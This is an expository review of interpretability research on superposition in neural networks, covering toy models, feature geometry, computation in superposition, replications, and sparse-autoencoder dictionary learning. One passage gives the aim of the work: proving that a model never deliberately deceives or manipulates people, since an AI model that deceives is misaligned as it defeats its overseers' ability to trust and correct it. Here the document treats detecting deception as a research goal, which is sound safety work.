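When the team plotted Dᵢ for every feature in the trained networks, the points clustered at these fractions and at 3/8, the value for eight features at the corners of a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees). In each row of the table, the features' dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions. The team had noticed this in its networks but did not know why. Fred Zhang, a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained in a comment on the paper that when the vectors are evenly spread, Dᵢ matches the leverage score, a quantity from linear algebra, and that a matrix's leverage scores always add up to its rank.

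Several of these shapes are solutions to the Thomson problem of how electrons arrange themselves on the surface of a sphere when they repel one another. If a fixed number of features have length 1 and the biases are zero, the feature benefit in the loss is constant, so minimizing the loss means placing points on a sphere so that they interfere as little as possible. The strength of the repulsion between these points follows a different rule than it does for electrons.

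The match is not exact. The best arrangement of five electrons is a triangular bipyramid, a triangle with one point above it and one below. Five features sharing three dimensions equally would form a cluster at 3/5, but the plot shows three features at 2/3 for the triangle and two at 1/2 for the pair, which again add up to 3. The triangle and the pair lie in perpendicular subspaces, so neither interferes with the other. The team suggested that this helps by limiting how many features can interfere at once.

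To test how far the shapes depend on the features being identical, the researchers took a pentagon of features that were each active 5% of the time and changed how often one of them was active. The other four moved away from that feature when it was active more often and closer to it when it was active less often. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the network dropped the rare feature. Networks in two dimensions often got stuck in the wrong shape during training, so the team trained each one several times and kept the best.

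Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry might be "too elegant to be true" and partly peculiar to their model. One reason for doubt is that the geometry depends on the loss. In *alternative models of superposition*, a loss that counts errors only on active features let a network fit dozens of features into two dimensions. That loss doesn't penalize false activity on inactive features, and this penalty is what limits the original model to five. The post took about 30 hours of work, and its authors say they are not confident in it.

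### Features that appear together

Real features are not independent. Fur, ears and eyes tend to appear in the same photographs. Such correlations change the loss in the earlier case of two features in one dimension, here each with an importance of 1 and an activation probability of 0.1. The antipodal pair has an expected loss of 0.0033 if the features are independent and zero if they never appear together. If they always appear together, both outputs are wrong whenever the features are active, and the loss rises to 2 × 0.1/6 = 0.033, the same as from dropping one feature. Storing the sum of the two features instead gives a loss of 0.1/12 = 0.008.

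The team trained small networks on linked features and found the same tendencies. With two pairs of features in two dimensions, features that always occurred together ended up at right angles, and features that never occurred together were opposite each other. With three linked pairs in two dimensions, there was no room for right angles, so the features in each pair lay side by side. In a larger network, with two sets of ten linked features in ten dimensions, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular, although the network as a whole was in superposition.

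Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features merged as the data became denser. They tracked how a network represented three correlated pairs in two dimensions as the activation probability rose. Below 0.05, it kept all six features apart, in a hexagon. Between 0.05 and 0.15, one pair collapsed into a single direction representing the pair's sum, and by about 0.25 all three had. Above 0.5, the solution was close to PCA. Superposition and PCA are therefore two strategies for the same problem, with superposition suited to sparse features and PCA to correlated ones.

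The experiments suggest that correlations in the data strongly influence which features share a direction, so different networks trained on the same data may group the same features. Researchers therefore may not be able to detect polysemantic neurons by comparing such networks, as they could if the grouping were random. Features that never co-occur tend to share a direction, which also fits the explanation in *Zoom In* for InceptionV1's neurons that respond to both dogs and cars.

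### Jumps during training

A feature's dimensionality can also change abruptly during training. The team tracked every feature in a network that ended with all its features in antipodal pairs. The dimensionalities stayed level for long stretches, then some features jumped to new values or swapped places as the loss suddenly dropped. The researchers compared this to electrons moving between energy levels. They suspected that the smooth loss curves of large models are the sum of many such small jumps, which would be hard to see individually.

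McGrath's exact solution suggests a cause. For some combinations of importance and sparsity, the loss has two separate minima, and the better one can be harder to reach during training. A network could then settle in one minimum and later move to the other.

Another experiment trained a network to represent six features, made up of two sets of three correlated features, in three dimensions. Training went through distinct stages, each with a visible change in the loss. The network first learned something close to PCA. In the run the paper illustrated, it then rearranged the feature directions step by step into an octahedron, in which features from different sets formed antipodal pairs. Other runs reached the same shape by different routes. The paper covered learning only as a side topic, and these observations come from a few selected networks.

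### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model fail. Superposition gives an attacker a way to do this. Without superposition, the output for feature 1 depends only on x₁, and the row for feature 1 in WᵀW is (1, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the row is something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), so small changes to many other features, each with the right sign, add up to a large false change in the output for feature 1.

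To measure the effect, the team calculated the most damaging input change for each feature and used the one that harmed the network most. Each change was at most a tenth of the average length of an input vector. As superposition formed, the network's vulnerability rose more than threefold and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

A rough calculation shows why vulnerability to attack should rise with the number of features per dimension. If one ignores the bias and the ReLU, the worst attack of a given length changes an output by that length times the length of the output's row in WᵀW. When the feature vectors have length 1, the squared length of that row is 1/Dᵢ, so the squared error that an attack can cause grows in proportion to the number of features that share a dimension.

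Training the network on such attacks reduced superposition, but removing it completely required attacks as large as 80% of the input, too large for this to be a practical remedy. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition, because there are convincing explanations that do not involve it. They noted that if superposition were a major cause, robust models should be easier to interpret but perform worse, because they would have to give up features. The experiment shows that superposition is enough to make a small network vulnerable, but not that it explains the vulnerability of an image classifier.

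### How many features can fit?

*Zoom In* had pointed out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This might suggest that a layer could store an almost unlimited number of features. Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics that studies how to recover a long, mostly empty list from a few measurements, sets a much lower limit. To recover any list of n numbers of which at most k are non-zero, one needs

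m ≥ C · k · log(n/k)

measurements, where C is a constant. In the toy model, about k = pn features are active at a time. Substituting this gives

m ≥ C · n · p · log(1/p)

so for a fixed p the number of features can grow only in proportion to m. The sparser the features, the more of them fit into each dimension. If C were 1, a network could store up to about 4 features per dimension at p = 0.1, 22 at p = 0.01 and 145 at p = 0.001. The researchers read the formula in terms of information: log(1/p) measures how surprising it is that a given feature is active, and np is how many are active on average.

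*Toy Models of Superposition* proves a version of the bound for its model. The proof assumes that W roughly preserves the lengths of sparse inputs and that the network recovers every input with at most k active features to within a small error. Such a network could serve as a compressed-sensing algorithm, so a known limit on those algorithms applies to it. A trained network does not have to recover every such input accurately, since it can drop features or do badly on rare combinations and still have a low average loss. But it must recover the features with only one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, whereas compressed sensing allows any computation.

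Later experiments with much larger toy models produced the same formula. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained networks with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. Although nothing in the data distinguished the features, narrow networks stored one group of them, always larger than the number of dimensions, and left out the rest almost entirely. As the width grew, the share of stored features rose continuously until the network stored them all. The width at which this happened grew in proportion to E·log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features.

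Guo and colleagues explain this by comparing the loss from dropping a feature with the loss from storing it. The first is the same at any width m, while the second falls roughly in proportion to 1/m, so above a certain width the loss is lowest when the network stores every feature. Their theory treats the overlaps between directions as random noise and includes no pentagons or tetrahedra, yet it reproduces the trends in the trained networks. The regular shapes found in 2022 may therefore matter mostly in small models, or in models where few features are active at once.

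### Which results the team expected to carry over

Elhage and colleagues expected real networks to show superposition, a mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and perhaps the link to adversarial examples. They were much less certain that the geometry and the learning dynamics would carry over.

The expectation about neurons came from a variant of the model. Like the residual stream, the original version has no privileged basis, and so no neurons to interpret. The team added a ReLU to the hidden layer, h = ReLU(Wx), which makes each of the m numbers a neuron, and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. At p above about 0.5, each neuron stood for one feature. Between 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features kept their own neurons, while the next three shared the other two neurons in a kind of binary code. Below about 0.04, every feature corresponded to a pair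 of neurons. The same layer can therefore contain both neurons that stand for one feature and neurons that stand for several, as in InceptionV1. The team pointed out that the hidden ReLU in this variant doesn't help with the task, and that networks learn to work around it whenever possible. Another experiment avoided this flaw by training a network to compute absolute values, and showed that a layer can also do simple computation on features in superposition.

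The researchers' best evidence for the toy models was that their predictions matched earlier observations of polysemantic neurons. This is a fairly weak test, because those observations had suggested the theory. The experiments do establish that gradient descent produces superposition when features are sparse, numerous and unequal in value. They could not show whether the features of a real network meet those conditions, because the researchers had built the conditions into the toy models.

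## 2022 to 2026: replications and tests of the toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested whether networks can also compute with features in superposition by training them to output the absolute values of their inputs, a task that needs the ReLU in the hidden layer. The features are again sparse, but an active feature now takes a random value between −1 and 1.

### Absolute values with too few neurons

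A single ReLU neuron cannot compute an absolute value because it returns zero for half of the inputs. Two neurons can, since

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −0.6, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.6. The team trained a network with three features and six neurons, and the network learned this solution, with one neuron for the positive side of each feature and one for the negative side.

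The team then trained networks with 100 features of declining importance and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each. Each neuron represented a single feature when the features were often active, but when they were sparse enough, neurons represented several features at once and the network still gave useful approximations of the absolute values.

At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic, while some others were highly polysemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several more, so nearly all of their strongest activations came from one feature and their weaker ones from a mixture. Looking only at the examples that activated these neurons most would therefore make them seem monosemantic, as could also happen with SoLU neurons. The team could not use the loss to measure how much extra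 computation superposition allowed, because changing the sparsity also changes the task.

The researchers traced how the sharing works in one of these networks. The simplest way for two features, a and b, to share a neuron is with input weights of [1, −1] and output weights of [1, 1]. The neuron then handles positive values of a and negative values of b, but each feature interferes fully with the other. Some neurons instead had lopsided weights, such as [2, −½] going in and [½, 2] coming out:

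- If only b is active, with a value of −1, the neuron's activation is ½. The output for b is 2 × ½ = 1, which is correct, and the output for a is ½ × ½ = 0.25, a small error.
- If only a is active, with a value of 1, the activation is 2. The output for a is ½ × 2 = 1, which is correct, but the output for b is 2 × 2 = 4, a large error.

A second neuron strongly inhibits the output for b in the second case. This pushes the total below zero, and the output ReLU then sets it to 0, the correct answer. Elhage and colleagues called this pattern asymmetric superposition. It explained most of what ordinary absolute-value neurons did not, though a few weights remained unclear.

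### How much computation fits?

Later theoretical work examined how many functions a layer can compute in this way. Most of it concerns yes-or-no features and the AND function, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. One neuron can compute one AND, as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but using one neuron for each pair of 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that a layer can compute all of these pairs with far fewer neurons. In their construction, each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it fires only if at least two of them are active. The average output of the neurons that connect to both A and B indicates whether both features are active. Suppose there are 50 such neurons, two of which also connect to a third feature, C. If A and B are active, all 50 fire and the average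 is 1. If A and C are active, only two fire and the average is 0.04. The method works because few features are active at once, so the neurons connected to A and B rarely connect to other active features.

The number of neurons this requires grows as a power of the logarithm of the number of features, or roughly as the square root of the number of features if the inputs are also in superposition. These results hold for very large networks and give little information about networks of practical size. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated that the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features. Using one neuron per pair of features would take about 500 billion, so the reduction is at most twentyfold, and allowing for the error tolerance makes it smaller.

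In a deep network, the small errors would also grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternated the computing layers with layers that reduce these errors. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network 10,000 neurons wide could then run a circuit with about a million features in each layer.

The number of features a layer can compute also has an upper limit, which Adler and Shavit (2024) derived by counting in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute 1,000 outputs in any order, depending on its weights. The weights then have to distinguish 1,000! possible orders, which takes about 8,500 bits. With one bit per weight and a single square weight matrix, the layer needs at least 93 neurons. In general, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Adler and Shavit proved a similar limit for networks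 that may make some mistakes, and they built networks that come close to it.

A layer may store many more features than it could compute, because the number it can store grows exponentially with its width if the number active at once stays fixed.

Shi and colleagues explain that this limit does not apply to the construction by Hänni and colleagues, which computes all m(m − 1)/2 pairs with only about √m neurons. The limit applies to an architecture that must be able to produce any chosen list of outputs, because its weights have to record which list. The construction always computes every pair, so its weights have no list to record.

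Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every AND readable from its activations. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, may therefore succeed by finding a combination of features that the network never uses. The same caution applies to features from sparse autoencoders. Hänni and colleagues acknowledged that their theory covers only yes-or-no features, and they considered it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

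### A toy model that failed and one that held up

None of these proofs shows that training finds such solutions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun et al., 2025) introduced a small model that seemed to learn one. It has 50 neurons and is trained to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse features. A network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest would have a loss of 1/12, or 0.083, per active feature, and the trained network had a lower loss.

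The improvement probably had another cause, according to Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The model represents its 100 inputs as random directions that overlap slightly, and a connection that bypasses the neurons carries this overlap to the output. In effect, the neurons learn to produce

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix that mixes a little of each input into the others' targets. When the researchers set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with the mixing also fell back to the simple solution as soon as they continued its training without it. The advantage grew with the size of M up to a point, which is hard to explain if it came from computing more ReLUs.

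Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the bypass. Under squared error, their network still computed half the features and ignored the other half. They then trained it on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors much more. Under squared error, an error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1, but under the fourth power it adds as much as 10,000. The network now handled all 100 features about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of the simple solution.

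The researchers could also explain how the network worked. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested. A network rebuilt from these sets and three fitted numbers had a loss only 13% higher than the trained one. Because the sets overlap, the network shrinks its outputs to limit false activity in the other features.

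Heimersheim worked on all three studies, and so contributed to both the mistaken example and its replacement. The replacement is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, and that the choice of loss matters. Language models train on next-token prediction rather than either of these losses, so the experiments don't show how strongly their training encourages computation in superposition.

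### The replications printed with the paper

Outside researchers replicated parts of *Toy Models of Superposition* without using the team's code, so a bug in that code is unlikely to explain the results.

Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the basic results, the clustering of dimensionalities at simple fractions, and the sudden jumps during training "with very little fuss". Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student at Tübingen, repeated the basic experiments and those with a ReLU in the hidden layer, with matching results. McGrath, whose exact solution revealed the phase in which two features have similar weights, also reproduced the basic results and the phase diagram. His calculation treated the frequent zeros in the data as infinitely narrow spikes and replaced the ReLU with a limit on the range of integration, which made it possible to calculate the average loss by hand.

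Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research replicated the phase diagrams and found that they look quite different with other activation functions. Where superposition begins is therefore partly a property of the chosen model. Redwood's researchers went on to study a variant with a quadratic activation function in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022). Shi and colleagues report that the deciding quantity there is kurtosis, which for features that average zero is

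E[x⁴] / E[x²]²

where E is the average over inputs. It is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. Above 3, the value for a normal distribution, features of middling importance share dimensions. Below 3, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. A feature that is +1 or −1 with total probability p and otherwise 0 has a kurtosis of p/p² = 1/p, so sharing can pay only if it is active less than a third of the time.

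Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer tried to remove polysemantic neurons from toy models. They gave the models enough neurons that features did not have to share them, then changed the initial weights and the training method until the models became monosemantic. They concluded that, at least in some limits, monosemanticity may not reduce performance. Elhage and colleagues were less optimistic, expecting that removing superposition from a network with a fixed number of neurons would badly hurt its performance. The two views are compatible because removing superposition does less harm to a model with spare neurons.

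Henighan and Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, added that the geometric shapes become cleaner when more features compete for space and training lasts longer. Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023) then applied the same approach to memorization and also measured how much of a dimension each training example takes up. Hobbhahn replicated most of those findings too.

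### Polysemantic by chance or by rotation

A model may have polysemantic neurons even when it has room for every feature. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with at least as many neurons as features. The random initial weights sometimes favour the same neuron for several features, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can preserve this arrangement through training. This fits the findings of Jermyn, Hubinger and Schiefer, who had to change the initial weights and the training, as well as add neurons, to reduce polysemanticity.

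Rotation is another possible cause of polysemanticity. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features that point in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the directions are perpendicular, so there is no interference, and the layer has no more features than dimensions.

Superposition predicts polysemantic neurons, but such neurons are weak evidence for it. Shi and colleagues also require that the feature directions overlap and that a decoder can still recover more features than the layer has dimensions. They found no measurement of how much each cause of polysemantic neurons contributes in a trained model. The main evidence for the toy models is their match with observed polysemantic neurons, and the rival explanations weaken it further.

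### Interference weights

When features are in superposition, the weights between them are too. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, returned to the 2022 network and treated it as a very simple circuit that should connect each feature to itself with a weight of 1 and to every other feature with a weight of 0. Five features arranged as a pentagon have 25 connections. The five that connect a feature to itself are real. The other 20 should be zero, but ten are 0.31 and ten are −0.81. These 20 are interference weights, which affect the output but serve no purpose and usually make the loss worse.

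The researchers trained two copies of a network with 100 features and 20 dimensions from different random starting points. Real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic's researchers had seen the same pattern in 2023 when they compared features from two small language models. This pattern suggests that real models have interference weights too.

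In that toy network, the real weights are mostly larger than the interference weights, so one could discard the small ones. The team therefore built a harder case, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complex circuit, in which the two kinds of weights have similar sizes. This resembled a feature for base64 text in the 2023 study.

The note considers two ways to tell the weights apart. One compares each weight with the ideal weight the circuit would have without superposition. The other removes a weight and measures how much the loss changes. Both require too much computation for large models, because 10 million features have 100 trillion possible connections. In the toy model, estimates that need less computation, such as a weight's size or how often it has an effect, recovered much of the important structure but missed some real weights.

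Interference weights may be the main obstacle to explaining how a model works on all inputs instead of one prompt at a time. Avoiding them was a major reason Anthropic's researchers turned to tracing single prompts. They suspected that researchers could ignore these weights when studying alignment, which concerns what a model is trying to do, but were not fully convinced. They asked readers to treat every claim in the note with low confidence.

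### Signs of superposition in trained models

The most direct search for superposition in language models used the open Pythia models. According to Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use only a few neurons at a time. In the early layers, single neurons responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three neurons separated one compound word almost perfectly from other combinations of the same tokens. This is what one would expect if several neurons together encode a feature that none encodes alone. The study did not try to show that a layer has more features than neurons.

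It also found evidence that single neurons matter less in larger models. Removing a neuron that detects French text raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

Other researchers have studied whether superposition can explain scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as the model grows. If many feature directions spread evenly through m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is 1/m. Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that the loss should therefore fall in proportion to 1/m, and it did in their toy models when superposition was strong. In open language models, they found that the loss fell as 1/m raised to the power 0.91, close to the predicted 1. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis treats each token as a feature and examines only the final step, which turns the model's vector into scores for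 the next token. Superposition could explain the trend, but the analysis doesn't test the earlier layers.

The link between superposition and adversarial examples has also been clearer in small networks than in full-sized ones. Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers and found that successful attacks closely followed the overlaps between the directions for different classes. When a network had a dimension for every class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. For full-sized networks, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations of more robust image classifiers more accurately, which they read as a sign of less superposition. But Bereska and colleagues (2025) used a different measure and found that the number of features can rise as a network becomes more robust. Neither measure counts the network's true features, so it is still unclear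 whether more robust networks have less superposition.

Elhage and colleagues also predicted that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons on each input, would have less superposition. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

### Does every feature have a direction?

All of this work keeps the assumption from *Zoom In* that features correspond to directions, known as the linear representation hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns only how a layer stores a feature, so the feature can still depend on the input in a complicated way. It does not imply superposition, since features could all have perpendicular directions.

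Other codes are possible, such as packing two numbers between 0 and 1, x and y, into one by using the first decimal place for x and the rest for y. With x = 0.37 and y = 0.5, the result is 0.35, which decodes to roughly 0.3 for x and 0.5 for y. Elhage and colleagues gave a similar example but thought networks were unlikely to rely on such codes, because most of their computation is linear and unpacking the numbers would take extra layers.

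The best-known test involved the board game Othello. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the toy models paper, and his colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves in randomly generated games. The training data contained only lists of moves, but a non-linear probe could read the board state from the model's activations. When they changed the activations to represent a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on that board. Linear probes could not recover the board state, which seemed to count against the linear representation hypothesis.

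Olah suggested that the model might linearly represent different features from the ones the probes looked for. Neel Nanda independently had the same idea and confirmed it experimentally. The model plays both sides, and it represents each disc as "mine" or "theirs", not as black or white. A black disc is "mine" on one move and "theirs" on the next, so a probe for "black" finds no consistent direction. Nanda also edited the model's internal representation of the board along the new directions, and the model played legal moves for the edited position.

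This is impressive evidence, because Olah made the prediction when the results pointed the other way. But it also shows why the hypothesis is hard to refute, since its defenders can always propose another set of features if one turns out not to be linear. Nanda's result is convincing because he found the actual features and showed that changing them changed the model's moves, rather than only suggesting that such features might exist.

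These results also depend on the definition of "linear". A common test is whether a flat boundary can separate the inputs that have a feature from those that do not. Hänni and colleagues proved that two features can pass this test even when no single MLP layer can make their AND pass it. They used a stricter definition, in which a linear readout must give nearly the right value on every input. Shi and colleagues report that Garg and colleagues (2026) showed how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear map to recover every feature in this way. The width has to grow roughly with the square of the number of features active at once, whereas compressed sensing needs a width that grows only in proportion to that number.

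The strongest counter-evidence comes from features that seem to need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, each in a two-dimensional plane. Replacing a model's position on a circle changed its answers on two tasks, which suggests that the model uses the circles. This evidence is disputed because several related one-dimensional features, squeezed into one layer, could also form a circle.

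Shi and colleagues separate a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that some features are linear, from a strong form, that all of them are. Circular features are evidence against only the strong form, so they don't undermine superposition, which requires only the weak form. But the strong form matters for sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activations as sums of single directions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that a model performing a counting task represented the count as a curve, which the learned directions split into separate pieces.

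## 2023 to 2026: dictionary learning and the growth of the teams

Near its end, *Toy Models of Superposition* asks how to undo superposition in a full-sized model. The researchers asked because they wanted to be able to show that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, which no existing method could do. They thought the most promising route was to list every feature in the model. With a complete list, a researcher could conclude that certain kinds of circuit do not exist, including kinds nobody had thought to test for.

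They qualified this in a footnote. People deceive one another, so a model that describes the world well will probably have a feature for deception, and it would be a mistake to look for the absence of one. A more useful claim would be that no deception feature takes part in particular circuits, but that requires understanding the circuits as well as the features.

### Three ways out of superposition

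If each feature had its own neuron, a list of neurons would be a list of features. If the features were perpendicular directions, a researcher could find one, subtract it from the activations and search what was left for the next. But in superposition the directions overlap, so subtracting one also removes part of the others. Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to deal with this: train models that have no superposition, find the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two.

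Penalizing the total activity of the hidden layer made it easy to train the toy networks without superposition, although the loss rose because the networks dropped their less important features. The team expected a much larger increase in a language model, which learns about many rare things, including people who come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. It hoped that a different architecture could avoid this increase, because models are limited by computation, not by the number of neurons. A model that used computation only for neurons that fire could have enough neurons to give each feature its own.

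Finding the directions after training leaves the model's performance unchanged. The mixed approach relies on training settling at a point where a small change in superposition barely affects the loss. Engineers should therefore be able to remove a little superposition with little increase in the loss, which might make the rest easier to decode.

By October 2023 the team had explored all three approaches and had given up on training models without superposition, because neurons could be polysemantic even in its absence. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that, after the mixed results with SoLU, Brian Chen trained models in which neurons typically fired one at a time. This rules out superposition, yet the neurons were still polysemantic.

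A small example shows how this can happen. A model has one neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but must guess among three tokens in the other three quarters of cases, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Training on squared error does not necessarily favour it, and the team could use squared error to decompose a model that was already trained.

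### How a sparse autoencoder works

Dictionary learning means finding a set of directions such that each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few of them. Bricken and colleagues tried several established algorithms for this but preferred the simpler sparse autoencoder, which could train on billions of activation vectors. A sparse autoencoder is also only about as powerful as a single MLP layer, so it was less likely than the established algorithms to find features that the model's own layers could not extract and use.

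The autoencoder takes the vector x that a layer produced for one token. Its encoder computes one number fᵢ for each learned feature, and its decoder adds up the features' directions dᵢ in those proportions:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = b_d + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here W_e is a matrix of weights, and b_e and b_d are biases. Training lowers the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

averaged over many tokens. The squared term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilt the activations. The other term, known as the L1 penalty, grows with the total activity of the features, and λ sets its strength. Multiplying by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, prevents the autoencoder from avoiding the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

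Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could represent the activations (3, 4) as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, for a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 times the third, for a penalty of 5λ. Both are exact, so training favours the single feature, which has the lower penalty.

In the same example, if λ = 1, the lowest loss comes from setting the third feature to 4.5 instead of 5, because this reduces the penalty by 0.5 and adds only 0.25 in squared error. The penalty therefore makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong features are, an effect called shrinkage. Anthropic still listed shrinkage as something to improve in April 2024.

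λ sets the trade-off between a short description of the activations and an accurate one. Anthropic's April 2024 notes give results for a one-layer model and an autoencoder with 131,072 features. To measure accuracy, the team replaced the MLP layer's activations with the autoencoder's output and calculated how much of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions remained.

| λ | Features active per token | Contribution of the MLP layer that survived |
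|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 98% |
| 5 | 39 | 96% |
| 10 | 20 | 91% |

### A test with known answers

In a language model, nobody can check the learned directions against the true ones, so Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture started with artificial data. They reported the results in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which came out in 2022, after the toy models paper.

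They chose twice as many random directions as the space had dimensions and created fake activations by adding up a few of these directions at a time. To make the data more realistic, they made some features more common than others and some likely to appear together. They then trained a sparse autoencoder and compared each true direction with the most similar learned one.

The autoencoder recovered the directions almost completely when the penalty was between roughly 0.03 and 0.3, even when it had up to eight times as many features as the data. This surprised the researchers, because an autoencoder could in principle rebuild the activations well from the wrong directions. That happened when the penalty was too weak, so a low reconstruction error doesn't prove that the features are right.

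For real models, the Conjecture researchers suggested training autoencoders of different sizes and checking whether they learn the same features, since there are many incorrect sets of features but only one correct set. When they tried the method on a small six-layer language model, the results differed so much from those on artificial data that they drew no conclusions.

Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey and his co-authors with focusing on the sparse autoencoder when Bricken's team was exploring it as one of several approaches. Outside Anthropic, Hoagy Cunningham and others continued the work and reached findings similar to Anthropic's at about the same time.

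### One layer, 512 neurons

For *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team trained a one-layer transformer with a 512-neuron MLP on 100 billion tokens of text. They called this kind of model the simplest language model that they "profoundly don't understand". They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They mostly studied an autoencoder with 4,096 features, of which 168 never fired in a test on 100 million examples.

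In such a small model, a feature affects the output almost linearly, so the team could calculate which next tokens it promotes. The autoencoder's training doesn't use this information, so it provides an independent check on what a feature means.

One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. The share is 98% when the feature fires strongly and 25% when it barely fires. The feature also raises the scores of tokens used to write Arabic. No neuron corresponds to it, so someone who studied only neurons would not have found it. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

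The team chose this example because it was easy to check. To find out how typical it was, Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activations, not just the strongest, which avoided a weakness the team saw in its earlier ratings of SoLU neurons. His score combined his confidence in an explanation, how well the examples and the promoted tokens fitted it, and how specific it was. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

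Jermyn rated only 162 features and neurons, so the team also had Anthropic's language model Claude write explanations of features and neurons, then use each explanation to judge whether the feature or neuron promoted a given token. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap between features and neurons was much smaller than in the human ratings.

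A dictionary of 4,096 features preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and one of 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. The team warned against reading these percentages as the share of the layer that it understood. It expected a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would require more features than the last.

### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries also split old features into more specific ones. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, the text encoding that had its own neuron in the SoLU models. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three. One fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 features had many more for base64.

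The tokenizer usually combines two digits in a row into one token, so another digit is unlikely to follow a single-digit token. The digit feature therefore gives digits much lower scores as the next token.

Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. They suggested that the model contains tight clusters of similar features, and that a small dictionary finds one broad feature for each cluster. If so, a small dictionary is still a useful summary. But this explanation undermines the plan to list every feature, because the number found depends on the size of the dictionary, and the team conceded that there may be no correct number. It also undermines the Conjecture test, since two dictionaries of different sizes can disagree without either being wrong.

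One of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. The team had expected separate features for the word and the subject. The sparsity penalty may push the autoencoder towards very specific features, because a single "the in physics" feature incurs a smaller penalty than two features that are active together. But specific features may also help the model. If it stored the word and the subject separately, its prediction would be the sum of what usually follows "the" and what usually appears in physics texts, whereas a combined feature can make a sharper prediction. Bricken and colleagues thought that the model did use combined features to some extent.

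### Universality in language models

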